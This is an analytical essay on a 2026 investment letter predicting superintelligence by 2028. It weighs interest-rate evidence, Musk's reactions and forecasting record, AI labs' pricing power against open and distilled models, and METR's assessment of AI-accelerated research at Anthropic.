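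Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this link between growth and interest rates to ask whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that speeds up growth about tenfold or causes human extinction. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which grew out of their 2023 essay, they argue that either prospect should raise long-term real rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be rich or to die soon. They found that higher growth expectations went with higher real rates in past data, and concluded from the low rates of the time that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

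In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at shorter periods, measuring American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner's argument predicts. In their model, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes less likely. The reason could be that investors had expected more from the releases.

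Neither study covers the AI progress of 2026, so investors may have changed their minds. Rates may also rise less than the theory predicts if enough people save more because they expect to lose their jobs to AI. An accountant who expects AI to take her job in 2028, for example, has good reason to save more now, even if the economy as a whole is about to get much richer.

Recent economic figures don't yet look like the start of a growth explosion. 虎嗅网 reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and that about three-quarters of that growth came from AI data centres and software. Borrowing may push interest rates up before growth does. The head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, said in September that the largest technology companies now spend more on investment than their operations bring in.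 They increasingly have to borrow the difference.

An investor who accepts all of Aschenbrenner's probabilities could also reasonably keep some bonds as insurance. According to 金融界, he sees about a 10% chance that an AI accident leads regulators to halt everything, and thinks shares could then fall 80%. Investors would probably expect slower growth and want somewhere safe for their money, and both would raise bond prices.

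### The Mona Lisa

A painting by Leonardo da Vinci easily passes Aschenbrenner's test. According to 晓静 and 凤凰网, he reasons that its value comes from its history and cultural meaning, and that no AI can make a unique historical object obsolete. A robot could paint a copy that matched every brushstroke, but the copy would lack the original's history because Leonardo did not paint it.

Copies of some luxury goods lower the price of the original. The price of mined diamonds, for example, fell as chemically identical laboratory-grown diamonds got cheaper. Copies of the *Mona Lisa* have not lowered the original's value in this way. A well-known 17th-century copy sold for €2.9 million at Christie's in Paris in 2021, while experts valued the original at $100 million for insurance in 1962, equal to more than $1 billion today.

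The economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Their value depends partly on other people not having them, as with the best view in a town. Economic growth can give everyone a better car but not the best view, so people bid up its price as they get richer.

*Art and Money* (Goetzmann, Renneboog and Spaenjers, 2011) found that art prices rose about 14% when the richest 0.1% of people gained one percentage point of total income. If AI made a small group of founders and investors extremely rich, the price of old masters could rise sharply. But the new rich would have to want them, and Aschenbrenner, according to Landymore, plans to save up for galaxies.

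Art's past returns are respectable but not exceptional. *Art as an Investment and the Underperformance of Masterpieces* (Mei and Moses, 2002) estimated a real return of 4.9% a year from 1875 to 1999, and found that the most expensive paintings tended to do worse. *Buying Beauty* (Renneboog and Spaenjers, 2013) found about 4% a year between 1957 and 2007. Even these figures may be too high, because owners are more likely to sell paintings that have risen in value. *Does It Pay to Invest in Art?* (Korteweg, Kräussl and Verwijmeren, 2016) corrected for this, which lowered its estimate of the average nominal return from 8.7% to 6.3%.

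Higher interest rates would make art harder to justify as an investment, because even art that keeps its value through superintelligence could be a worse investment than short-term government bills. A $10 million painting that gains 4% a year is worth $14.8 million after ten years, but the same money at 10% grows to $25.9 million. The painting also needs insurance and storage, may take months to sell, and can lose a fifth of its price to auction fees. Educating Silicon's essay *Investing for the Singularity* (2024) argues that when the world is changing very fast, investors should demand a much higher premium for assets that are hard to sell.

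The *Mona Lisa* belongs to the French state, and French law forbids selling works in national museums. According to 金融界, Aschenbrenner acknowledges in the letter that the painting is not for sale. The example is best read as a joke that illustrates a serious principle. No art appears in the published accounts of his fund.

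## Elon Musk's reply

Elon Musk posted about the letter twice on 28 November 2026 on X, which he owns. In the first post he joked that the fund should rename itself Lack of Situational Awareness. He added, partly at his own expense, that it would be a pity to waste hubris, as he knew better than anyone. The line seems to play on "a mind is a terrible thing to waste", the slogan of an American college scholarship charity.

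The second post, which came a few hours later according to 凤凰网, was friendlier. Musk agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence and robots will far surpass all human activity. But he described the growth as an exponential curve with extreme swings, like a sine wave, and said the exact timing of investment decisions therefore matters greatly.

The news service 新浪财经 (2026) published a Chinese translation of the second post at 10:23 am Beijing time on 29 November, which was 6:23 pm on the 28th in California. Musk also made the first post on the 29th, Beijing time, so he published both between 8 am and 6:23 pm California time on the 28th.

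### How the press reported it

The Ukrainian site Internetua (2026) headlined its story *Маск заявив, що штучний інтелект і роботи перевершать людей у всіх видах діяльності* ("Musk said that artificial intelligence and robots will surpass people in all activities") and mentioned his reservation only further down. The Russian news agency СИА (2026) included both the prediction and the reservation in its headline. Without the reservation, Musk's reply seems to endorse the letter, although he had just made fun of the fund that sent it.

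In Taiwan, 三立新聞網's *爆倉後再豪賭！AI股神預言2028超級智慧 看衰輝達「撐不過幾年」* (2026) makes the opposite mistake by presenting the joke as Musk's counterattack on an investor who doubts that Tesla and SpaceX are worth their current prices. That motive is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Musk then agreed with Aschenbrenner about the technology.

On 29 November, *Business Insider* included Musk in a round-up of reactions from technology investors, and he was kinder than some of the others. СИА reports that Ross Gerber, who runs the investment firm Gerber Kawasaki, told Aschenbrenner to stop publishing silly forecasts and predicted that his updates on AI would end within three years. The analyst Brad Freeman posted a *Scooby-Doo* picture in which Aschenbrenner's mask comes off to reveal Cathie Wood, a fund manager famous for bold technology forecasts.

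According to Internetua, *Fortune* thought Musk's comment could be read as doubt about Aschenbrenner's timetable. This reading seems natural in the Ukrainian and Russian versions of the post because they omit the clause about the swings. With the clause included, Musk seems to be talking mainly about prices. An investor can be right about the long-run trend, and even about the date of superintelligence, and still buy at a bad time.

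Suppose the value of AI companies doubles every year, while their share prices swing from twice that value to half of it and back, taking a year each way. An investor pays $200 at a peak for shares worth $100. A year later the shares are worth $200 but sell for $100, so the investor has lost half the money even though the shares' value doubled. After another year they are worth $400 and sell for $800. An investor who held on has quadrupled the investment, but one who had borrowed heavily, as Aschenbrenner's fund had before its July loss, would have had to sell at the bottom.

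### Musk's own dates

Musk's own forecasts are another reason to doubt that he thinks 2028 is too early. In August 2026 he posted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, excluding only work that shapes atoms, such as building or repairing things. This includes everything a lawyer, programmer or financial analyst does on a computer, so it comes close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects superhuman AI researchers at about the same time but full superintelligence only in the following year, so Musk's forecast for digital work is slightly more aggressive.

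He went further on 22 November, six days before his reply, when he posted, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" (quoted in Mark, 2026, *Elon Musk*). If that were literally true, his August forecast would have come true more than a year early. It seems more likely that he was using "super intelligence" loosely, and the post is weak evidence of when he expects AI to surpass people at everything.

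In July, Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humanity combined in about five years, or around 2031. Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he meant this to include knowledge, behaviour and culture. According to SmokingJoe's summary of the interview in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he also doubted that people would still be in control in ten years, and compared the coming gap between AI and humans to the one between humans and chimpanzees. The 2031 estimate is consistent with his August post, because an AI could outperform every individual lawyer in 2027 and still fall short of what eight billion people can do together.

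### The record of his forecasts

Musk's forecasts have usually been early, often by years. The table lists some of the main ones about AI and robots.

| Date of forecast | What Musk expected | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |
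| 2022 | AGI | 2029 | Still open |
| April 2024 | AI more capable than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| April 2024 | AI more capable than all humans combined | 2029 | Still open |
| January 2025 | Several thousand Optimus robots doing useful work | End of 2025 | Missed |
| February 2026 | Space is the cheapest place to run AI | August 2028 to February 2029 | Still open |
| July 2026 | AI exceeds the intelligence of all humanity | About 2031 | Still open |
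| August 2026 | AI is superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Still open |

Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 is most relevant to the letter. By then, AI models could beat nearly everyone at competition mathematics and programming, but they still failed at much of a competent office worker's ordinary work. Someone who counts only test scores might call the forecast partly right. By Aschenbrenner's timetable, Musk was at least two years early.

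His deadlines have also moved later as time has passed. In April 2024 he expected AI to surpass any single person in 20 months. In August 2026 he expected it to surpass people at all digital work in 16 months. He expected AI to surpass all of humanity within five years in 2024, and in 2026 he still put that about five years away. In July 2020, he told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. The thresholds differ a little, but his deadlines have stayed about as far away as before, so he has learned less about the date than each new announcement suggests.

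If the August forecast slips by another two years, AI will become superhuman at digital work at the end of 2029, a year after the latest date that fits Aschenbrenner's forecast. It may not slip that far. AI has improved enormously since 2024, and Musk was right to expect fast progress when many people did not.

He has been less reliable about machines that act in the physical world. He expected a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020, but the company opened its first small robotaxi service, in Austin, in June 2025. In January 2025 he was confident that several thousand of Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots would do useful work by December. A year later he told analysts that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories did not use it in any material way. He does sometimes meet a deadline. In August 2021 he promised an Optimus prototype for the next year, and Tesla showed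 one in September 2022, though building one robot for a demonstration is much easier than having thousands do useful work.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, calls Musk an "unreliable narrator". Musk's agreement with Aschenbrenner adds little evidence for 2028, because he was already predicting something similar and has made such predictions too early before. Those early predictions are enough to justify caution about his forecasts.

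### Robots and markets

The two men don't clearly disagree about robots either. Musk's exception for atoms implies that digital work comes first and physical work later, as in Aschenbrenner's timetable. According to 凤凰网, the letter forecasts that robotics may have its "ChatGPT moment", a sudden advance that makes the technology useful to many people, late in 2027. Musk said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that Tesla would probably be selling humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027.

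Aschenbrenner and Musk disagree much more about who will make money from robots. Aschenbrenner expects Tesla to lose most of its value as AI makes expertise cheap, while Musk wrote in September 2025 that the Optimus robot would eventually account for about 80% of Tesla's value.

A superhuman engineer could quickly design a rival to Optimus. If a good design were enough to compete, robots would become a cheap commodity and Tesla would earn little from them. Musk has named the hand, real-world intelligence and mass production as the hard parts of a humanoid robot. AI might copy the software in weeks, but a competitor would still need motors, gears, suppliers and a factory that can make millions of reliable hands. If those took long to build, Tesla would have a few years' advantage. The letter's argument is therefore weaker against Tesla than against a company that sells only software, at least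 until robots can build robot factories.

They may also disagree about the price of computing power. In February 2026 Musk appeared on a joint episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast and Cheeky Pint, which is hosted by John Collison, one of the first investors in Aschenbrenner's fund. In the episode, *Elon Musk on Space GPUs, AI, Optimus, and his manufacturing method*, Musk predicted that space would be the "most economically compelling place to put AI" within 36 months, and probably closer to 30. Solar panels in orbit can get sunlight almost all the time, and a satellite doesn't have to wait for a grid connection.

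That would put cheap orbital computing between August 2028 and February 2029, just before the year in which Aschenbrenner expects computing to rent for $26 per kilowatt-hour. If SpaceX could launch large amounts of capacity more cheaply than it could be built on the ground, it would ease the shortage behind Aschenbrenner's price, and neoclouds and fuel-cell makers would lose some of their advantage. But if rockets and chips stayed scarce, computing could remain expensive everywhere even if space were the cheapest place for AI. Musk's forecast threatens the fund's bet only if he can launch at a very large scale, and his record with physical machines suggests that this will take longer than he thinks.

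Timing would matter even more if another of Musk's predictions came true. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his forecast that money will not matter in 2036. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla replied that this would happen "only if the politics permits this great abundance". An investor who accepted Musk's forecast would have less than ten years to earn a return and spend it, so waiting five years for a price to recover would use up half the time.

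### What Musk stands to gain

Musk has unusually large and conflicting financial interests in the letter's claims. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could give him about $1 trillion in shares over ten years. To receive all of it, he must raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion and meet operating targets that include delivering a million robots. He benefits when investors believe that robots will surpass human workers, but he would lose an enormous amount if they also believed that Tesla would soon be worth little. In his reply, Musk agrees that robots will surpass human workers but does not address whether Tesla will lose its value.

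SpaceX competes with Anthropic, the fund's favourite company, and also supplies it. In February 2026, SpaceX took over xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Musk argued in August that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did. Landymore could make no sense of the reason he gave, but the company has a clear commercial interest in being first.

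Aschenbrenner estimates that the rent Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing rose about 60% in October. If the increase applied to the whole lease, it added $750 million a month if $1.25 billion was the old monthly rent, or about $470 million if that is the new one. Musk therefore profits from the scarcity of computing that Aschenbrenner is betting on, even though Grok competes with Claude for customers.

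These interests give Musk good reason to promote superintelligence and robots, so his agreement is weaker evidence than the same words from someone with nothing to sell. But he also has a motive to embarrass an investor who expects his companies to fail. Whatever his motives, anyone can check his point about timing against the fund's results, and his remark about hubris suggests that he includes his own forecasts in the warning.

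### Aschenbrenner's response

Neither 凤凰网 nor СИА reports a public answer from Aschenbrenner. He had partly conceded Musk's point about timing before Musk made it, since he admits the loss in the letter and the fund has stopped borrowing. But he has not softened his view of the market. According to 凤凰网, he writes that either the fund or the market will look very foolish in a year. That year ends in late November 2027, about five weeks before Musk's deadline for superhuman AI in all digital work.

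## Will the leading labs keep their pricing power?

Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, praised the letter but thinks its conclusions depend on how the frontier labs compete. He posted his view on X on 28 November, the same day as Musk's replies. According to 网易's *Situational Awareness合伙人信中的66张图表* (2026), he wrote that Aschenbrenner's most important assumption is that recursive self-improvement will produce an oligopoly, in which a few sellers have real power to set prices. Baker thinks this market's structure could be the most important variable in technology investing over the next two to three years.

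### Who keeps the gains

Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 to review a set of contracts, and an AI model can do the same work with $5 of computing. If only one lab has such a model, it can charge several hundred dollars and still win the customer. If four labs have one, each can take business from the others by charging a little less, and the price falls towards $5. The review is worth as much as before, but the customer now keeps nearly all the savings.

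If the labs compete hard, Baker expects the gains from AI to go to customers, computing suppliers, and established companies that already have many customers. The letter writes off some of these companies. Microsoft, for example, could buy AI from whichever lab was cheapest and include it in Office. Nvidia could sell chips to a dozen labs instead of a few powerful enough to design their own. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* quotes a similar point Baker made in July, that two or three dominant labs with 90% inference margins would be "net negative for every other layer" of the AI industry.

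Cheap AI wouldn't help all established companies, though, because their competitors could buy it too. Microsoft also has hundreds of millions of users, and TSMC has factories, but a software company such as Synopsys has fewer advantages besides its expertise. Baker's objection is therefore stronger for companies with customers, licences or factories than for those with only expertise.

It also affects the fund's bets unequally. 凤凰网 reports that Baker thinks all three main bets, on Anthropic, memory chips and computing power, depend on the labs' oligopoly. But by his own reasoning, computing suppliers gain when labs compete. If competition eliminated the labs' margin of more than $9 per kilowatt-hour while chips stayed scarce, chip owners could collect part of that money. The fund might then lose money on Anthropic and recover some of the loss on Nebius.

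### Nvidia's moat and the labs' moat

凤凰网 also reports that some analysts, whom it doesn't name, accuse Aschenbrenner of inconsistency. He argues that Nvidia will fail because AI makes engineers and intellectual property less valuable. But Anthropic's main assets are also engineers and intellectual property, namely its training methods and models. If AI can rewrite the software that ties customers to Nvidia, it should also help a rival lab work out how to train a model as good as Claude.

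Adam Majmudar, a researcher at OpenAI, criticised the same part of the letter. Internetua, citing *Business Insider*, reports that he found flaws in the argument that companies will lose their competitive advantages because of AI, but does not give his reasons. OpenAI would be one of the biggest winners if Aschenbrenner were right, so self-interest probably does not explain the criticism.

Aschenbrenner's letter partly answers the analysts' objection, although he wrote it before they raised it. He agrees that an ability becomes cheap once many labs have it, but expects self-improvement to widen the leader's advantage. The first AI able to reproduce Anthropic's methods would probably belong to Anthropic or a close rival, which would already be using it to develop better methods. Nvidia's moat is different because its software stays useful for years. A copy of CUDA would still be valuable if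 it took a competitor a year to make, but few people will pay much for a model that only matches the Claude of a year earlier.

The two claims can therefore both be true if the leader stays ahead. At the old pace, four months of progress multiplies effective compute by about 2.2. At three times that pace, which Aschenbrenner expects for 2027, four months multiplies it by ten. A rival that stayed four months behind would fall much further behind in ability. But the rival could speed up too, with its own AI or by paying to use the leader's. If it kept the gap in effective compute at a factor of 2.2, it would be only about six weeks behind. Self-improvement favours the leader mainly if the leader keeps its best models to itself for a while, or has many more chips to run them on.

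Aschenbrenner also argues that each new model can reliably do work the last one couldn't. Customers compare the price of a translation with the prices of other models, but they may compare the price of a finished program with the wages of the team that would otherwise write it. Small improvements can matter a lot on long jobs. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 98% to 99% raises its chance of completing a 50-step job without a mistake from 36% to 61%.

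As evidence, he cites Anthropic's disclosure that model versions less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. NetEase cautions that this doesn't prove lasting pricing power, because many customers move to the latest version when it comes out. A phone maker can also earn most of its money from recent models while competition keeps its profits low.

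### How close the rivals are

Anthropic's lead over the other large labs is small. In late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on an index of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, though Mowshowitz noted that customers couldn't use it yet. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken it by mid-November. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was three points behind Fable on that index and level with it on one from the research group Epoch AI. Meta also began competing at the frontier in October, when it released Muse Wonder.

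A lab with no spare chips has little reason to undercut its close rivals, because it couldn't serve the customers it would win. The current shortage of computing power may therefore be holding prices up, and competition could get much tougher once the labs have chips to spare.

Open-weight models put more direct pressure on prices. Anyone can download their trained parameters and run them, so many hosting companies can sell the same model and compete on price. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites Epoch's estimate that the best open models were three months behind the best closed ones on average from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months behind in 2026. Progress also sped up, so the gap in ability has probably grown by more than a third. If AI was improving 1.5 times as fast as before, four months of progress equaled six months at the old pace, twice the earlier gap. A wider gap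 supports Aschenbrenner, but Epoch published the estimate in May, before several strong open releases.

One of these was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has since released K3.1 Pro. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported. Meta gave away Muse Spark Open, which runs on two desktop computers, according to *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026). Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI reported that month that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Ergo therefore failed more than twice as often on that test as Opus, which is not Anthropic's best model. Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

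### What customers pay

No lab can hold its price for long on work that last year's models could do, because the price of any given level of ability falls very fast. Nicolas cites estimates of 10-fold and 13-fold declines a year. Labs charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3 cost $60 in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024.

But most customers don't keep buying models that are only as capable as last year's. The next table uses figures Nicolas takes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies. The price differences and the January share of spending are calculated from the other figures.

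| Paid use on OpenRouter | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a million tokens, closed models | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Price of a million tokens, open models | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Closed price divided by open price | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Closed price minus open price | $0.93 | $0.44 |
| Closed models' share of tokens | 68% | 30% |
| Closed models' share of spending | about 90% | 72% |

If the price of a fixed level of ability fell 10-fold per year, it would have dropped 82% in those nine months. The average price of closed models fell only 57%, which suggests that customers spent part of the saving on better models.

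Nicolas sees the rising price ratio as evidence that the labs can stay ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI typically release a new model every eight weeks, and open models take twice that long to catch up, so the labs have a newer model to charge a premium for before the premium on the old one disappears. But the table also supports Baker, because the price difference in dollars has halved and closed models have lost a large share of both use and spending.

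Developers on OpenRouter are probably more sensitive to price than most customers, since they chose a marketplace that makes models easy to compare. Corporate spending on AI is moving in the other direction, with Anthropic and OpenAI now receiving 86% of it, up from 67% a year ago. Corporate spending is the better guide to the labs' profits because they earn much more from it than from OpenRouter.

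The summer of 2026 partly tested Baker's view. In July, Big Technology reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and SpaceX's Grok 4.5 were competitive with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on some tests, with Grok at less than half of Opus's price and Muse Spark at a fraction of it. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, possibly because of cheaper rivals, but these rivals had not forced it to give up its margin. Its inference margin for the first nine months of the year was about 85%. The third quarter brought in half of the revenue for that period, so a collapse in that quarter's margin would have shown in the nine-month figure.

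### Switching and copying

Most customers could leave a lab fairly easily. A company that sends its requests through a standard interface can often try another model by changing a few lines of code, though it has to check that the results are still good enough. According to internal figures that Dubach cites in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, the largest corporate customers of the AI search company Perplexity use 30 models on average. He thinks the only serious obstacle to switching is a model that a lab has trained further on a customer's own data, and few customers have one.

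Software is also starting to choose which model to use. Google's new Gemini agent picks a model for each job by quality and cost, though for now it chooses only between Gemini and Claude. Microsoft has released a small model that directs requests to other models. Patience argues that whoever chooses the model owns the relationship with the customer. This matters for Anthropic because it makes nearly half its sales through cloud partners, including Amazon and Google, which have their own models to promote. Patience also reports that two customers supplied about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly $3.3 billion. Customers that large can afford to test cheaper alternatives.

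So far, Anthropic's existing customers have stayed and spent far more each year. The labs are also trying to make leaving harder. Normal Tech's *Up the Stack* argues that their likeliest route to lasting profit is through products and services built on the models and deliberately made hard to leave. A bank whose agents keep two years of notes, permissions and procedures in one lab's system can't move them quickly. The makers of jet engines, Aschenbrenner's favourite comparison, similarly earn much of their profit from parts and maintenance over an engine's long life. But this would be an ordinary software moat, the kind he expects AI to destroy. An agent that can move a company's code off CUDA can probably also move a bank's records out of Claude.

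Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, makes a technical lead harder to keep. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains a cheaper model to give similar answers, avoiding much of the research that went into the original. The blogger thomaaaskirk argues in *Unit economics vs. the singularity* that this lets the copier charge less, until competition pushes prices down to the cost of computing. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

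Nobody can distil a model before they have access to it, so distillation shortens a lead without removing it. With a release every eight weeks and a four-month delay before open models catch up, a lab usually has about two generations of models that no open one can match. If distillation cut the delay to six weeks, an open model would equal the lab's best for two weeks out of every eight. Long agent tasks are probably harder to copy than short answers, because a model doing them must learn to respond to errors and test results.

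### A rival at a tenth of the price

Ergo's results can show how a customer might choose. Suppose a leading lab charges $10 for a programming task and succeeds 85% of the time, while a rival charges $1 and succeeds 65% of the time. If a person has to repair each failure at a cost of *R*, the average cost per task is:

Leading lab: 10 + 0.15*R*

Rival: 1 + 0.35*R*

The two are equal when *R* is $45, which pays for less than an hour of a programmer's time in the United States. Customers whose failures are cheap to fix would choose the rival, and the others would stay with the leading lab.

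A customer with reliable automatic tests can do better by sending every task to the rival first and paying the leading lab only for the 35% that fail. The average bill per task is $1 + 0.35 × $10 = $4.50, and the customer gets at least as many successes as it would from the leading lab alone. The lab's revenue per task drops from $10 to $3.50, although its model is still better.

The effect on the lab's profit is much larger than on its revenue. A lab with Anthropic's costs spends $14 of every $100 of revenue on running its models and $44 on training. Patience reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, which leaves $31 for salaries and other costs. Suppose half the lab's revenue comes from routine work for which customers would accept the rival's model.

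| What happens | Revenue | Running models | Training | Other costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $100 | $14 | $44 | $31 | $11 |
| The lab keeps its price and loses the routine work | $50 | $7 | $44 | $31 | −$32 |
| The lab matches the rival's price on routine work | $55 | $14 | $44 | $31 | −$34 |
| It loses the routine work but fills the free chips with new work at the old price | $100 | $14 | $44 | $31 | $11 |
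| It fills them with new work at twice the old price | $150 | $14 | $44 | $31 | $61 |

Losing half its revenue saves the lab only $7, because training and salaries cost the same as before. Losing 13% would wipe out the profit. Matching the rival is slightly worse than letting the customers go, since the lab would receive $5 for work that costs $7 to run. It could offer a smaller model of its own or spend less on training, but cutting training risks losing the lead that keeps its other customers.

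Customers who pay $5 instead of $50 for routine work keep the other $45, as Baker expects. The last two rows show Aschenbrenner's answer. While chips are scarce, a lab can move them from routine work to work its previous model couldn't do, and it may end up earning more if customers value that work more. The lab's profit therefore depends on whether it can find valuable new work as fast as rivals take over the old.

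### What would settle the argument

As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish its accounts every quarter. Its inference margin, together with the cost of renting AI chips, will show who is getting the gains. If the margin stays near 85% through 2027 while rents rise, the labs will have kept their pricing power. If the margin falls while rents rise, the gains are going to computing suppliers. If both fall, the gains are going mostly to customers.

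Epoch's estimate of how long open models take to catch up will provide an earlier sign. If it stays at four months or more while progress speeds up, the leaders are extending their lead, as Aschenbrenner expects. If it drops below eight weeks, open models will match the labs' best models before the labs can replace them. Amazon's sales may provide the first evidence, since Amazon can now offer its customers both Claude and a model that costs a tenth as much.

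## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Aschenbrenner's date for superintelligence depends on his claim that AI already speeds up AI research. The best evidence for that claim is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, less than three weeks before the letter. METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. Most of the staff who worked on the study concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks.

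### What METR had to go on

METR's study took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined test scores, including those of unreleased models, along with records of training compute, headcount and AI use. It did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

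METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR acknowledged readers therefore have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

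### How METR reached 1.9

Most of the public evidence comes from a single index, AECI, which is Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI. It combines the results of many tests into one score. A statistical model uses these results to estimate both how hard each test is and how capable each AI model is, so a good result on a hard test counts for more than one on an easy test. Most of the tests set a clear goal and have answers that a computer or a person can check.

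METR found that the scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year after it, or 1.9 times as fast, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the day most employees got access. Without the unreleased models, Mowshowitz notes, the data could also fit a single jump in the spring of 2026 with no lasting change of pace.

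The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that part of the measured speed-up isn't real. Alternatively, other labs may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would probably make 1.4 the misleading figure.

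The next table applies these estimates to Aschenbrenner's model, which splits progress equally between hardware and algorithms. The table assumes that hardware has kept its old pace and that index points rise in proportion to progress as he measures it. His median forecast for 2027 requires algorithms to reach a pace of 5.

| METR's estimate | Overall pace | Implied pace of algorithms | Further increase needed to reach 5 |
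|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.2-fold |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.8-fold |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.8-fold |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 4.8 | 1.04-fold |

AI research would need almost no further acceleration to meet Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 if the top of METR's range is correct. If the bottom is correct, research has barely sped up so far and would have to accelerate very suddenly.

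The comparison period could also exaggerate the change. Anthropic progressed rather slowly before late 2025, so even a normal pace afterward would look fast. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress sped up after 2023, apparently because of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so METR's earlier period combines about a year of older models with eight months of reasoning models. Some of the later speed could come from reasoning models and have little to do with AI's help in research.

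Still, METR's conclusion doesn't seem to be wishful thinking. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also considered non-public evidence when it chose "about twice". A speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times seems most reasonable, and it matches Aschenbrenner's estimate of the present pace.

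### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, so if the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and would by itself have raised the pace to about 1.7.

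In the interviews, one researcher said that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments untried, and that they now test far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. Nobody can compare Anthropic with a version of itself that doesn't use AI, so any percentage given for AI's share is a judgment.

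Anthropic's estimates have moved in the same direction. In April 2026 it described the acceleration as "well short of" a lasting doubling, and in August it wrote that AI made its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the August document gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but she thinks it already has.

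METR found that AI so far mainly helps people do research, with early signs of more independent work in some parts of model training. Aschenbrenner expects Claude to fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027. Even if METR's estimate is exactly right, his forecast would require AI to go from mainly helping researchers to doing half of the work on its own in about eight months.

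### Agent hours and lines of code

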